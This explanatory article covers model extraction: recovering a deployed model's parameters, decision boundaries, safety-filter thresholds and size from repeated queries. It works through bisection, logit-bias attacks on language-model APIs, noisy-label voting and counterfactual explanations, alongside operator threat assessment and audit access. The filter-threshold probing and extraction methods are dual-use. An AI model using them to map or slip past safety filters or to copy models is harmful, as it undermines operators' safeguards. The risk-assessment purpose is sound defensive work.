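# Inferring an AI model's parameters, thresholds and capabilities from repeated queries

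## What a model's answers reveal

When a machine-learning model runs behind a website or a programming interface (API), it stays on its operator's servers, and outsiders see only what they send in and what comes back. Someone who collects enough of these exchanges can still work out things the operator never published, including where the model's decisions change, how strict its filters are, roughly how large it is, what it does well and, for some small models, its parameters. Researchers call recovering a model's parameters, or making a working copy of it, model extraction or model stealing.

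Suppose a bank's loan classifier answers only "approved" or "refused", based on yearly income and existing debt. A questioner sets the debt at $10,000 and submits two applications. The classifier refuses the one with an income of $20,000 and approves the one with $84,000, so the answer changes somewhere between those incomes. Each further application at the midpoint halves the gap, and six more place the threshold between $49,000 and $50,000. The same eight steps with a debt of $20,000 place it between $69,000 and $70,000. If the bank's rule is a straight line in income and debt, each extra $1,000 of debt requires about $2,000 of extra income, and the sixteen applications have located the line to within about $1,000 of income for debts between $10,000 and $20,000.

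### The parts of a model

Each of those sixteen exchanges is a query: one input, together with the answer that comes back. Behind the answers, suppose the bank's model computes, with money in thousands of dollars,

z = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 3

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and approves the loan when the score reaches 0.5. The numbers 0.1, −0.2 and −3 are the model's parameters, which training sets. The shape of the calculation (two inputs, one weighted sum, one curve that squeezes the result between 0 and 1) is its architecture; for a neural network that would include the number of layers and their width. The 0.5 is the threshold, the score at which the decision changes. "Approved" is a hard label, an answer that states the decision and attaches no number to it. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision flips, here the line on which income equals 30 plus twice the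 debt.

The questioner has found the line but still does not know the parameters, because multiplying all three by ten would push the scores towards 0 and 1 without changing any decision. Approvals and refusals alone do not reveal the threshold either. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 shifts the line by about $4,000 of income, but so does changing the −3 to −3.4. The parameters could be worked out if the bank printed the scores. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that d + 1 scores are enough to determine all the parameters of this type of model when it has d inputs, so three queries would be enough here.

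A language model is also a classifier, with a very large number of classes. Given some text, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a fixed vocabulary, and uses these scores to pick the next token. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. If the vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Their natural logarithms, called log probabilities, would be about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between log probabilities equal the gaps between logits, so someone who reads the log probabilities can recover the logits except for a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect the probabilities.

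In its last step, a language model produces the logits by multiplying a shorter internal vector by a matrix, written as W in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). The length of that vector is the model's hidden dimension. In Meta's LLaMA models, the hidden dimension runs from 4,096 to 8,192, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, each with its own logit. Hidden dimension tends to rise with a model's total size, which is one reason outsiders want to know it.

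### Which outputs give away the most

Interfaces differ in how much of this information they return. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, order a classifier's possible outputs from least to most revealing: the label alone, the label with its score, the top few scores, all the scores, and the logits. Much the same order holds for language models. Carlini and colleagues measured the difference each step makes by counting the queries needed to learn one token's logit on interfaces that offer a "logit bias", an option that lets the user raise or lower chosen tokens' logits before the model picks a token.

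| What the interface returns | Queries per logit learned | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Full logits | one query gives every logit | as printed |
| Top five log probabilities | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Log probability of the top token only | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| The chosen token, with no number | 3.7 (best of three methods) | 18.0 |
| Response time | gives no logits | none |

The top-five method needs only 0.25 queries per token because the questioner uses the bias to push four chosen tokens into the top five and keeps the fifth place for a reference token, so each query gives four gaps. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the table implies about 25,000 queries for one complete set of logits with the top five log probabilities, 100,000 with one, and 370,000 with none. Removing the log probabilities therefore made extraction take about fifteen times as many queries but didn't prevent it. The best method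 without log probabilities was also more precise than the one that read a single log probability, which has to infer a token's logit from a tiny shift in another token's probability and so magnifies rounding error. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model that returned full logits, and OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after hearing of the results.

How much a restriction helps also depends on what the questioner wants. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of an image classifier with 1,000 classes, once from all its probabilities and once from only the top five. With labels for a tenth of the training images, their larger copy reached 84.8% top-five accuracy using all the probabilities and 85.0% using only five, so hiding the other 995 did not make the copy less accurate.

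Plain text reveals less, but it still leaks information about a model's size. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) estimates a model's hidden dimension, number of layers and parameter count with average errors of about 40%, 25% and 65% respectively, but its method is expensive because it needs about 800 billion tokens. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses a cheaper method, deriving conservative lower bounds on size from how well a model continues famous texts it has memorised.

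Response time reveals little per query, but operators tend to forget that they are publishing it. Many services store their work on a prompt and answer faster when the same prompt, or the same opening, is sent again. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) found seven providers that shared this stored work across users, so one customer could learn something about another's prompt from a fast reply. The timings also gave evidence that OpenAI's embedding model, which turns text into vectors, is a decoder-only Transformer, which nobody outside the company had known. In this design, later words do not alter how the model processes earlier ones.

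### The counting argument

A yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit. Angluin (1988) writes in *Queries and Concept Learning* that a membership query, which asks whether one item belongs to an unknown set, "returns one bit of information". So n such answers can form at most 2^n different sequences. The questioner cannot distinguish two models that produce the same sequence, so n answers can tell apart at most 2^n configurations. Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not raise this limit, because the strategy is then a tree that forks once per answer and has at most 2^n ends.

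Identifying a threshold may take only a few yes-or-no answers. If an operator sets it to a multiple of 0.01 from 0.00 to 1.00, there are 101 possible values; six answers are too few to distinguish them, but seven might be enough. A whole network requires far more. A billion parameters stored at 16 bits each make 16 billion bits, and even if only half of those bits affect behaviour, identifying the right setting takes at least eight billion yes-or-no answers. More detailed answers can carry more than one bit each. One label out of 1,000 carries up to about 10 bits, one token out of 100,000 up to about 17, and a score printed at double precision up to 64.

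An operator should rely on this argument only to a limited extent. It limits how many possibilities the answers can distinguish, but a questioner with prior knowledge has fewer to distinguish. The loan questioner needed only sixteen queries because a straight line was a good guess.

The counting argument can also underestimate the number of queries needed, since many models reveal far less than a bit per answer. Angluin describes an unknown set that contains exactly one string of n binary digits. Almost every membership query gets the answer "no" and rules out one string, so the worst case takes 2^n − 1 queries. For n = 20 that is 1,048,575, while the counting argument gives only 20. Neural networks can have the same problem even when they output their logits. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks whose output is zero except on a tiny patch of the input space, so a questioner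 learns nothing about the patch until a query lands in it. With 8-bit inputs, a network of this kind only nine units wide can take on the order of 256³ queries, about 17 million. These networks were constructed for a proof, and trained models usually take fewer queries, but a safety filter with one rare special case would present the same difficulty.

### Accurate copies, faithful copies and equivalent ones

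Reports that someone has "stolen" a model can mean different things. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a copy gives the right answer. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. Functional equivalence is much stronger, and requires the copy's outputs to match the original's on every possible input, up to numerical error. Ten invented loan applications are enough to show that accuracy and fidelity can differ.

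| Application | Right decision | Original | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| 2 | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| 3 | approve | refuse | approve | refuse |
| 4 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 5 | refuse | approve | refuse | approve |
| 6 | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| 7 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 8 | approve | approve | refuse | approve |
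| 9 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 10 | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| **Accuracy** | | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| **Fidelity** | | | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Copy A makes better loan decisions than Copy B but matches the original model less closely. A competitor who wants a working product would choose A. Someone who wants to know which bad loans the bank will approve needs B, because B reproduces the original's mistake on application 5. The table doesn't show that B is functionally equivalent to the original, since the two may still differ on an eleventh application.

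A copy can become accurate after few queries. On a set of photographed house numbers, Jagielski and colleagues trained a copy that reached 95.8% accuracy after 250 queries, against 97.4% for the original, though they made the task easier by giving the copier all of the original's training images without their labels. High fidelity, meaning close agreement with the original's answers, is harder to get by training. In another experiment, on small pictures of clothing, they trained copies on the original's answers and reused its random starting point and data order. Agreement still reached only 93.7% on ordinary test images and fell to 65.7% on random noise, so a fidelity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs were used to measure it.

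No number of queries can recover a model's exact weights, because different weights can produce identical behaviour. In the common type of network that Jagielski and colleagues study, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged, as does reordering the units within a layer along with their connections. Answers alone can at best reveal a functionally equivalent network, one that gives the same output for every input. Even when both sets of weights are known, deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

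An auditor can compare a copy with the original on randomly sampled inputs, as Angluin proposed for a similar purpose. If the two disagreed on more than 1% of inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement in 300 random ones would be below 0.99^300, or about 5%. This bounds the disagreement only for inputs drawn the same way.

Papers on this subject define their terms differently. Carlini and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean agreement on all inputs, which is called functional equivalence above. *JudgeStealer* (2026) divides existing work on language models into extraction of behaviour, usually by training a smaller model on the answers (distillation), and extraction of a component, such as the weights of one layer.

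### Early work

Angluin assumed a cooperative teacher who answers questions about a concept. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) instead studied a spammer querying a spam filter. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages and simulated a spammer who could see only whether a message got through. The spammer wanted a message that would pass with as few changed words as possible, which required only partial knowledge of the filter's decision boundary rather than a copy of the filter. In over half of the successful runs, the spammer changed at most 17% more words than the minimum possible. The median run took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and the word list. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the attack could not begin because the spammer found no single word that changed the filter's decision.

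Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's commercial prediction services, then extracted them as an outside customer would. They copied one model, a decision tree trained on a German credit data set, with 1,150 queries in about ten minutes, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. This was easy because the services returned precise confidence values. When the researchers used only class labels, their copies of several kinds of model still agreed with the originals on over 99% of the input space, but required up to 100 times as many queries.

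Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017) criticized that demonstration in *Adversarial Learning: A Critical Review and Active Learning Study*. Its queries were random points that looked like no real customer's data, so they argued that a service watching for outliers would easily catch them. They also noted that the demonstration left out large networks and inputs with very many features. Carlini and colleagues partly weakened this second criticism in 2024, when they extracted the whole final layer of two OpenAI language models for under $20. They extracted only that layer, however, and saw no obvious way to reach the next.

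### Boundaries, thresholds and capabilities

Mapping a boundary and finding a threshold differ mainly in what the questioner is trying to estimate. Mapping a boundary means finding where, among all possible inputs, the answers change. Finding a threshold means estimating one number, such as the score above which a safety filter (a classifier that checks a model's inputs or outputs) blocks a message. The boundary consists of the inputs that score at the threshold, but an outsider who has located it still has to learn what that score is if the filter returns only hard labels, such as "blocked" or "allowed".

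A capability profile is a set of success rates on different kinds of task, each estimated with some sampling error. With 400 independent tasks, the error is about five percentage points either way at 95% confidence. Halving it takes four times as many tasks, whereas halving the error on the loan boundary took only one more query. Someone with a given query budget (the queries, tokens, accounts or dollars available) may therefore be able to locate a boundary very precisely but measure a skill only roughly.

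The results of one activity can be used in another. For example, Nikolić uses a profile, a list of how often a model correctly continues well-known texts, to bound the model's number of parameters.

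## Deciding what has to stay secret, and from whom

An assessment starts with a list of assets, which are the facts about a deployed system that an outsider would benefit from knowing. For each asset, the operator needs to know how much harm disclosure would do and whether they can change it afterwards.

| Asset | What happens if outsiders learn it | Can the operator change it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
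| Weights | A competitor gets the product without paying to train it, and an attacker can study it offline, with no filter and no logs | No. Retraining gives a new model, but the old copy still works |
| Architecture and size | Competitors can estimate what the model costs to run, and attackers can choose a similar public model to practise on | Only with the next model |
| Filter thresholds and rules | Attackers know roughly which harmful messages the filter will miss | A threshold in minutes; a rule may need days of rewriting and testing |
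| Capability profile | Attackers learn which harmful tasks the model does well, and competitors learn where it is weak | Only by further training or by restricting access |
| Identity of the model served | Customers may discover a cheaper substitute, and attackers can reuse what worked on the same model elsewhere | Yes, at once, but not what past customers received |

Not all of this information needs to be secret. A customer who pays for one model should be able to find out if the provider is serving another. Operators already publish much of what their models can do because it helps sell them, though they may still want to withhold how well the models perform dangerous tasks.

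*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives two conditions that a secret should meet if a defence depends on it. The defender should be able to replace it easily after a leak, and nobody should be able to extract any information about it by querying the system. An encryption key meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to a model's outputs fails the second, because someone querying the model can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

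None of the five assets meets both conditions. A threshold is easy to replace, but an attacker can infer it from the system's decisions. The weights of a large language model are much harder to extract (the 2024 attack on OpenAI's models recovered only the final layer), but an operator can't replace them quickly. So weights need strict access controls, but a plan for changing thresholds matters more than restricting access to them.

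### Who is asking

Published experiments report what a method cost but not what anyone would pay for it, so an operator has to guess each questioner's budget and compare it with that cost.

A competitor is limited mostly by money. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the 800 billion tokens needed to estimate a language model's size from plain text would cost $800,000, and the estimate would still be rough. A competitor with that much to spend might prefer to buy the model's answers and train a copy on them.

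An attacker may need only one input that works. The operator can close accounts, so the attacker will probably run out of them before running out of money. A bulk mailer with many accounts might manage the thousands of queries that Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer typically needed, but a person with one account probably couldn't. Customers probably send far fewer queries to probe the model, but these attract little notice because they are mixed in with months of ordinary paid traffic.

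Outside researchers can have more capacity than an operator expects. In *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020) tested whether Twitter was quietly hiding some users from suggestions, search results and conversations. They checked more than 2.5 million profiles from 86 machines and reported no throttling. They checked about 100 profiles a second, a rate at which the whole collection takes about seven hours. They found hidden restrictions on 2.3% of the profiles around randomly chosen users, but on only 0.5% of those around French members of parliament. Twitter had blamed bugs, but the researchers concluded that random bugs were unlikely to explain the clusters of restricted users they saw.

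An external auditor usually works by agreement with the operator, who therefore sets the budget.

### The case against secrecy, and the reply

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher system should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy got hold of it. Security engineers have since extended this principle well beyond ciphers. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) accept that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack. But they object to relying on that secrecy, because doing so creates a false sense of security and, in the field's experience, leads to weaker designs.

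Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, try to model that experience mathematically. In their model, hackers choose which system to examine. Good hackers report the flaws they find and bad ones exploit them, and the bad ones usually earn more from a discovery. Hackers face a cost only when they examine a closed system. This deters mostly the good hackers, so a bad one is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in the closed system. With enough hackers, this holds in every equilibrium (every situation in which no hacker would gain by choosing differently). The number need not be large, because if five hackers on average pick a system, the chance that nobody does is under 0.7%. The proof requires at least some good hackers to face no cost in examining open systems, and Park and Park say that it does not immediately extend to the case where everyone faces a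 small cost.

The model also assumes that reporting a flaw leads to a repair, which fits a software bug better than a threshold. A classifier trained on data makes mistakes on both sides of its threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful messages but also more harmless ones, so no setting eliminates the errors, and anyone who knows the threshold knows roughly where to find them. Hall and colleagues similarly concede that full disclosure can make an AI system less useful for its purpose, because people game a metric once they know that decisions depend on it. They know of no good analogue for this in security research.

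### When applicants know the cutoff

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) model this kind of gaming as a two-player game. A decision-maker publishes a classifier, and the people it judges may then change their features, which takes money or effort. The decision-maker aims to classify people correctly according to their original features.

Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores 0.70 or more, and that 0.70 is also the score at which applicants become good risks. Raising a score by 0.01, perhaps by opening accounts that don't affect whether the applicant repays a loan, costs 1 unit, and approval is worth 10. An applicant at 0.65 spends 5 units to reach the cutoff and has a net gain of 5. For an applicant at 0.60, the cost equals the benefit. Hardt and colleagues assume that an indifferent applicant leaves his score alone, but this example assumes he raises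 it. Everyone from 0.60 up to 0.70 therefore raises their score to the cutoff, and the lender approves them all even though they are still bad risks.

A lender who expects this can raise the cutoff to 0.80. Only applicants who started at 0.70 or above can then afford to reach it, so the lender's decisions are correct again. But some good applicants now have to pay for approval they used to get for free.

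| Original score | Cutoff 0.70 | Cutoff 0.80 | Cutoff 0.80, if each 0.01 costs 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | refused | refused | refused |
| 0.65 | pays 5, approved wrongly | refused | refused |
| 0.72 | approved free | pays 8, approved | refused wrongly |
| 0.77 | approved free | pays 3, approved | pays 6, approved |
| 0.83 | approved free | approved free | approved free |

The applicant at 0.72 does worst. If she doesn't game her score, the lender refuses her although she would have repaid. If raising a score costs her twice as much as it costs others, gaming it doesn't help either, because reaching 0.80 would cost 16 units for a gain of 10.

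In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define "social burden" as the average cost that qualified people would have to bear to get a positive decision. For the three qualified applicants in the table, it rises from 0 to about 3.7 units when the cutoff moves to 0.80, and to about 7.3 if their costs are doubled. They prove, for a broad class of cost functions, that a decision-maker who becomes more accurate by raising the cutoff to counter gaming always increases this burden. They also examined 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so under a simple cost model each rise in the cutoff widened the gap in burden between the two groups. They advise choosing a cutoff between the two extremes, which here are 0.70 and 0.80.

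Hiding the new cutoff would make matters worse for this lender. Suppose the cutoff is 0.80 but applicants believe it is 0.75. Good applicants below 0.75 pay to reach 0.75, and the lender refuses them. Those between 0.75 and 0.80 do nothing because they think they have already passed, and the lender refuses them too. If applicants instead believe it is 0.84, the good ones below 0.74 give up.

In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) define the "price of opacity" as the extra error a decision-maker suffers when people have to guess the classifier. They measured it on 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper, using a classifier already adjusted for gaming. Opacity added about nine percentage points of error when applicants had seen only a few past decisions, and still added about four when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had little information,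 the lender refused roughly half of the good applicants it would have approved under full disclosure. Secrecy can also reduce error, when applicants' wrong guesses cancel the classifier's own mistakes.

Frequently moving the cutoff can create a different problem by increasing the decision-maker's mistakes. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, model applicants who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones, with each rule counting a fraction γ as much as the one after it. In the worst case, this multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by a factor on the order of 1/(1 − γ), or about ten when γ is 0.9. The bound applies to a decision-maker who is still learning the right rule. In this model, one who knew a perfect rule from the start and never changed it would make no mistakes, whether or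 not the rule was public.

A decision-maker can also disclose partial information about its classifier. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), the decision-maker announces a set of possible classifiers that includes the real one. Choosing the best set is NP-hard when applicants' prior beliefs can take any form, but a lender could still publish a range for its cutoff without finding the best range.

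These results fit a lender better than a safety filter. A lender wants good applicants to succeed and loses business when they aim at the wrong score, whereas a filter's operator gains nothing by helping someone get a harmful message past it. The filter's counterparts to good applicants are users whose harmless requests score near the threshold, such as a nurse asking about overdoses. They mostly need to know which subjects the filter covers and how to appeal. It therefore seems sensible to publish the filter's rules in general terms, leave the threshold unpublished, and choose it on the assumption that attackers will find it. Hardt and colleagues similarly call secrecy "not a robust solution", since information leaks and outsiders can often learn a classifier from its decisions, but they allow that some classifiers may need it to perform well.

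### What auditors ask for

External auditors often want the assets that an operator keeps from everyone else. Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that sending queries and reading the answers is not enough. With the weights and internal activations, an auditor can run stronger attacks, interpret the model's workings more thoroughly and test what further training would bring out. With the code, training details and results of internal tests, an auditor can also examine how the company built the model and design tests that target its likely weaknesses.

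Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat query access as the minimum an auditor should have, because it gives evidence about the system itself rather than a description of it. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, detected sensitive topics in a model's training data, hidden instructions to persuade users, and access to restricted documents from the model's answers alone. But they could compare those answers with the answers of models whose properties were known, and an auditor of a large commercial system may not have such a collection.

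Demands for access became more specific in 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes "deep, secure access to non-public information" in its definition of an audit. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), outside evaluators typically get limited access, information and time, which makes them more likely to miss a dangerous capability. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI expects companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the word, so the paper proposes a set of access levels. It acknowledges that an evaluator with enough access could leak proprietary information, though it considers this unlikely. It also points to safeguards from other industries, such as dividing duties among several people.

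Researchers who have no agreement with the company also risk a lawsuit or a closed account. Under proposals for a research safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing models in good faith. Park and Park count a promise not to sue as part of what makes a system open, because fear of legal action deters people who would otherwise report flaws.

The EU's AI Act requires most providers of general-purpose models to document the architecture, the number of parameters, and how they trained and tested the model, and to give this to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. The public is entitled only to a summary of the training content. An operator covered by this rule can therefore keep a model's size from competitors but not from the authorities. It should record who has received the figure, because a leak may have come from one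 of them rather than from queries to the model. In the United States, members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose full title includes "Independent Evaluation, and Reporting", on July 23, 2026. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites that bill along with an October 2026 Reuters report about a fight over how much of such independent reviews to make public.

### The worksheet

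Each row of the worksheet pairs one asset with one questioner and records the interface, the budget, and the error at which an estimate becomes harmful. When recording the budget, an operator should assume that the questioner chooses queries well, because well-chosen queries reveal much more than random ones. Suppose a questioner wants to know which of two classes a model belongs to, the classes differ in only one respect, and a share ρ of possible queries reveals nothing about it. The chance that m random queries are all useless is ρ^m. From this, Helm and colleagues derive that, given enough known models for comparison, ln(δ/2) / ln ρ queries, rounded up, are enough to do better than chance with a failure probability of at most δ. For δ = 5%, that means 36 queries if 90% of possible queries are useless and 6 if half are.

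Here is the row for the lender in the example, before it raises the cutoff.

| Asset | Interface | Questioner | Budget | Error at which an estimate becomes harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval cutoff (0.70) | "Approved" or "refused"; applicants know their own scores | A website that pools applicants' results | 500 results a month | Anything less than 0.10 above the true cutoff |

The questioner is realistic. Ghalme and colleagues mention a German platform that collected people's data to reverse-engineer the secret credit score of the agency SCHUFA. The last column follows from the costs in the example. If the website's estimate is 0.10 too high, applicants aim for 0.80, which is worth the cost only for those who started at 0.70 or above, so no bad risk gets through. If the estimate is 0.05 too high, they aim for 0.75, which is worth the cost for everyone who started at 0.65 or above.

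If the 500 scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they lie about 0.002 apart, so the website can locate the cutoff about fifty times more precisely than it needs to. Even 20 results, about 0.05 apart, would be enough. Secrecy therefore can't protect this cutoff, and the lender should set it as if it were public. With the cutoff at 0.80, knowing it exactly would not help a bad risk get approved, unless some applicants can raise their scores more easily than the lender assumed.

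## Locating a decision boundary from labels alone

The website in that example could use only the results applicants sent in, and 500 results narrowed the cutoff to a range about 0.002 wide. Someone who can choose which scores to submit needs only nine queries for the same precision, because they can use each answer to choose the next score.

### Bisection

The loan questioner in the first example used this method, which is called bisection. After each query at the midpoint, the questioner keeps the half whose ends have different labels. This shrinks a starting gap of length L to L/2^n after n queries, so a precision of e takes log2(L/e) queries, rounded up. With L = 1, ten queries leave a gap of 1/1,024, or about 0.001, and twenty leave one of just under a millionth. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) compares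 bisection with querying randomly drawn inputs, which takes on the order of 1/e queries, or about a thousand for a precision of 0.001.

### Straight boundaries with many features

With d features, a straight boundary is the set of inputs for which w1x1 + … + wdxd = c. The equation contains d + 1 numbers, but only their ratios matter, so d boundary points determine the boundary. The points must be in general position, meaning that each adds a constraint the others don't imply. With three features, for example, the three points must not lie on one line.

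A boundary over 20 features therefore requires 20 points. Locating each point to one part in a million takes 20 queries, so the total is about 400, not counting the queries needed to find the starting pairs of inputs with different labels.

The points should also lie far apart. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute which further answers a set of past answers already determines, if the boundary is straight. The sixteen loan applications in the first example all had debts of $10,000 or $20,000. Their answers determine every decision at a debt of $15,000, except for incomes between $59,000 and $60,000. At a debt of $60,000, far outside the range of the queries, they leave the decision open for every income between $145,000 and $154,000. The calculation works for any collection of answers, including unplanned ones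 such as the pooled results on the website.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured how many queries this takes on a classifier of handwritten digits with 64 features. They recovered its boundary to within 0.0001 using 900 queries, which would have cost $0.09 at Amazon's prices. The simple count gives 64 × 14 = 896 queries, but the close match is partly luck because they measured error as the distance between the true and estimated directions of the boundary.

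### Curved boundaries

No fixed number of points determines a curved boundary. The questioner can approximate it with flat pieces, each touching the boundary at one point, but the number of pieces needed for a given accuracy grows quickly with the number of features. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, analyse the case where the approved region is smooth and has no dents. With n randomly placed pieces, the share of inputs that the approximation misclassifies shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−2/(d−1)), where d is the number of features. Halving the error takes twice as many pieces with three features, but 1,024 times as many with 21. If the boundary is flat, halving the error with 21 features takes 21 more queries, one for each boundary point.

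The questioner also needs the direction of each flat piece, and can estimate it from the labels of nearby inputs. From a boundary point, the questioner tries short moves in several directions, counts each move as positive if the resulting label is "approved" and negative if it is "refused", and adds the moves up. Moves towards the approved side reinforce one another, and the sum points roughly at right angles to the boundary.

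For the loan classifier, one boundary point is an income of $50,000 with a debt of $10,000. Four queries, each changing either income or debt by $1,000 up or down, show that more income helps and more debt hurts. Summing the results gives income and debt equal weight, as if each extra $1,000 of debt required $1,000 of extra income. Adding four diagonal moves of the same length raises that estimate of the extra income to about $2,400, against a true value of $2,000. More directions would bring it closer, but halving the error takes about four times as many labels. The moves must also be short enough that the boundary looks straight, but longer than the error in the boundary point, because with shorter moves every label may be the same.

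### Answers that vary

A single wrong label can make a bisection fail, because the search continues in the half that doesn't contain the boundary. If each label is wrong 20% of the time, the probability that ten steps are all correct is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The usual remedy is to send each query several times and take the majority answer. With nine repeats, the majority is wrong about 2% of the time, so a ten-step search takes 90 queries and fails about 18% of the time. With 15 repeats, it takes 150 queries and fails about 4% of the time.

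A failed search also ends with a gap of 0.001, so it looks as precise as a successful one. The questioner can often detect the failure by querying both ends of the final gap again. If the cutoff is 0.3 and the search wrongly recorded a refusal at 0.5, it will close in on 0.5, where fresh answers at both ends will mostly be "approved".

Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that majority voting works whenever every label is more likely to be right than wrong. If labels are wrong with probability ρ, the number of repeats in their bound grows as 1/(1 − 2ρ)², so raising the share of wrong labels from 20% to 40% multiplies that number by nine. They also tested a more query-efficient method on the 64-feature classifier with 40% of its labels flipped. It took 36,546 queries, about forty times as many as without noise, and would have cost only $3.65.

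Voting works only if the system makes a new random draw each time it receives an input. If the system instead stores its first answer, or computes the "random" part from the input, the same input always gets the same label and repeating it gives no new information. The questioner then has to vary the input slightly and take the majority label among these neighbours. This makes the result less precise, because neighbours on opposite sides of the boundary have different correct labels. An assessor can find out which case applies by sending one input twenty times and then sending twenty versions that differ in some trivial detail.

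Errors may also concentrate near the boundary, where bisection makes most of its queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a system that draws a slightly different model for every query, which makes labels close to the boundary nearly random. Their query-efficient methods failed against it. Adding up labelled inputs drawn at random from all directions, as in the loan example, still worked, but took up to 10,000 queries for an error of about 0.1 and around ten million for 0.001.

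### Choosing the next query

Bisection is the simplest case of active learning, in which a learner uses the answers so far to choose the next input to label. One approach tracks every rule consistent with those answers and picks an input that splits the remaining rules as evenly as possible, so that either answer eliminates about half of them. For complicated models, nobody can list the remaining rules, so the learner trains a copy of the model on the answers so far, generates many candidate inputs, queries the one the copy is least certain about, and retrains.

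Chandrasekaran and colleagues observed that any active learner that can generate its own inputs can be used as an extraction attack. The attacker runs the learner and uses the deployed model to label its inputs. If the learner reaches an error of ε with probability 1 − δ after q queries, so does the attacker. An operator can therefore use published results on active learning to estimate how many queries extraction takes, and a better learning algorithm reduces that number even if the deployed model doesn't change.

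Choosing queries more selectively reduces the number needed by widely varying amounts. Tramèr and colleagues compared methods on straight boundaries, using only labels. A line search needed about 2,050 queries on average to work well, while retraining a copy on inputs where its predictions were uncertain reached over 99% agreement with 827 queries. On small neural networks, neither method did much better than random queries, and the copies took 108,200 queries on average to agree with the originals on about 98% of random inputs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues later refined the retraining method for a type of classifier with curved boundaries. On one data set, the refined method needed 48 queries instead of 10,901 and was slightly more accurate. On another, it needed 1,001 instead of 11,301, but accuracy fell from 98.5% to 94.5%.

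*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) attributes most of the reported success of extraction to the data that attackers already hold, rather than to clever queries. It notes that the best active learning methods improve results on a standard set of small photographs by at most 7% when the learner can label 5% of the images. Chandrasekaran and colleagues themselves note that for some rules, a learner that chooses its queries needs almost as many as one that queries at random. An operator estimating a questioner's query budget should therefore also ask what data the questioner has, since a competitor with a million real customer records starts far ahead of someone who has to invent inputs.

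### Counterfactual explanations

When some services refuse someone, they also return a counterfactual explanation, which describes a similar input that would have been accepted, such as "you would have been accepted with a debt of $8,000". Lenders and others use these explanations to meet transparency requirements and help applicants improve their chances. But the closest such input lies on the decision boundary, so one query provides a point that would otherwise take ten or twenty queries to find.

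An explanation that gives the closest successful application can also reveal the boundary's direction. Dissanayake and Dutta prove that the straight line from an input to the closest point on a smooth boundary meets that boundary at a right angle. Suppose the bank refuses an applicant with an income of $40,000 and a debt of $20,000, and explains that the closest successful application has an income of $46,000 and a debt of $8,000. The applicant would need $6,000 more income and $12,000 less debt, so a dollar of debt counts twice as much as a dollar of income. This ratio and the suggested point together give the exact boundary, which the sixteen label-only queries had only approximated.

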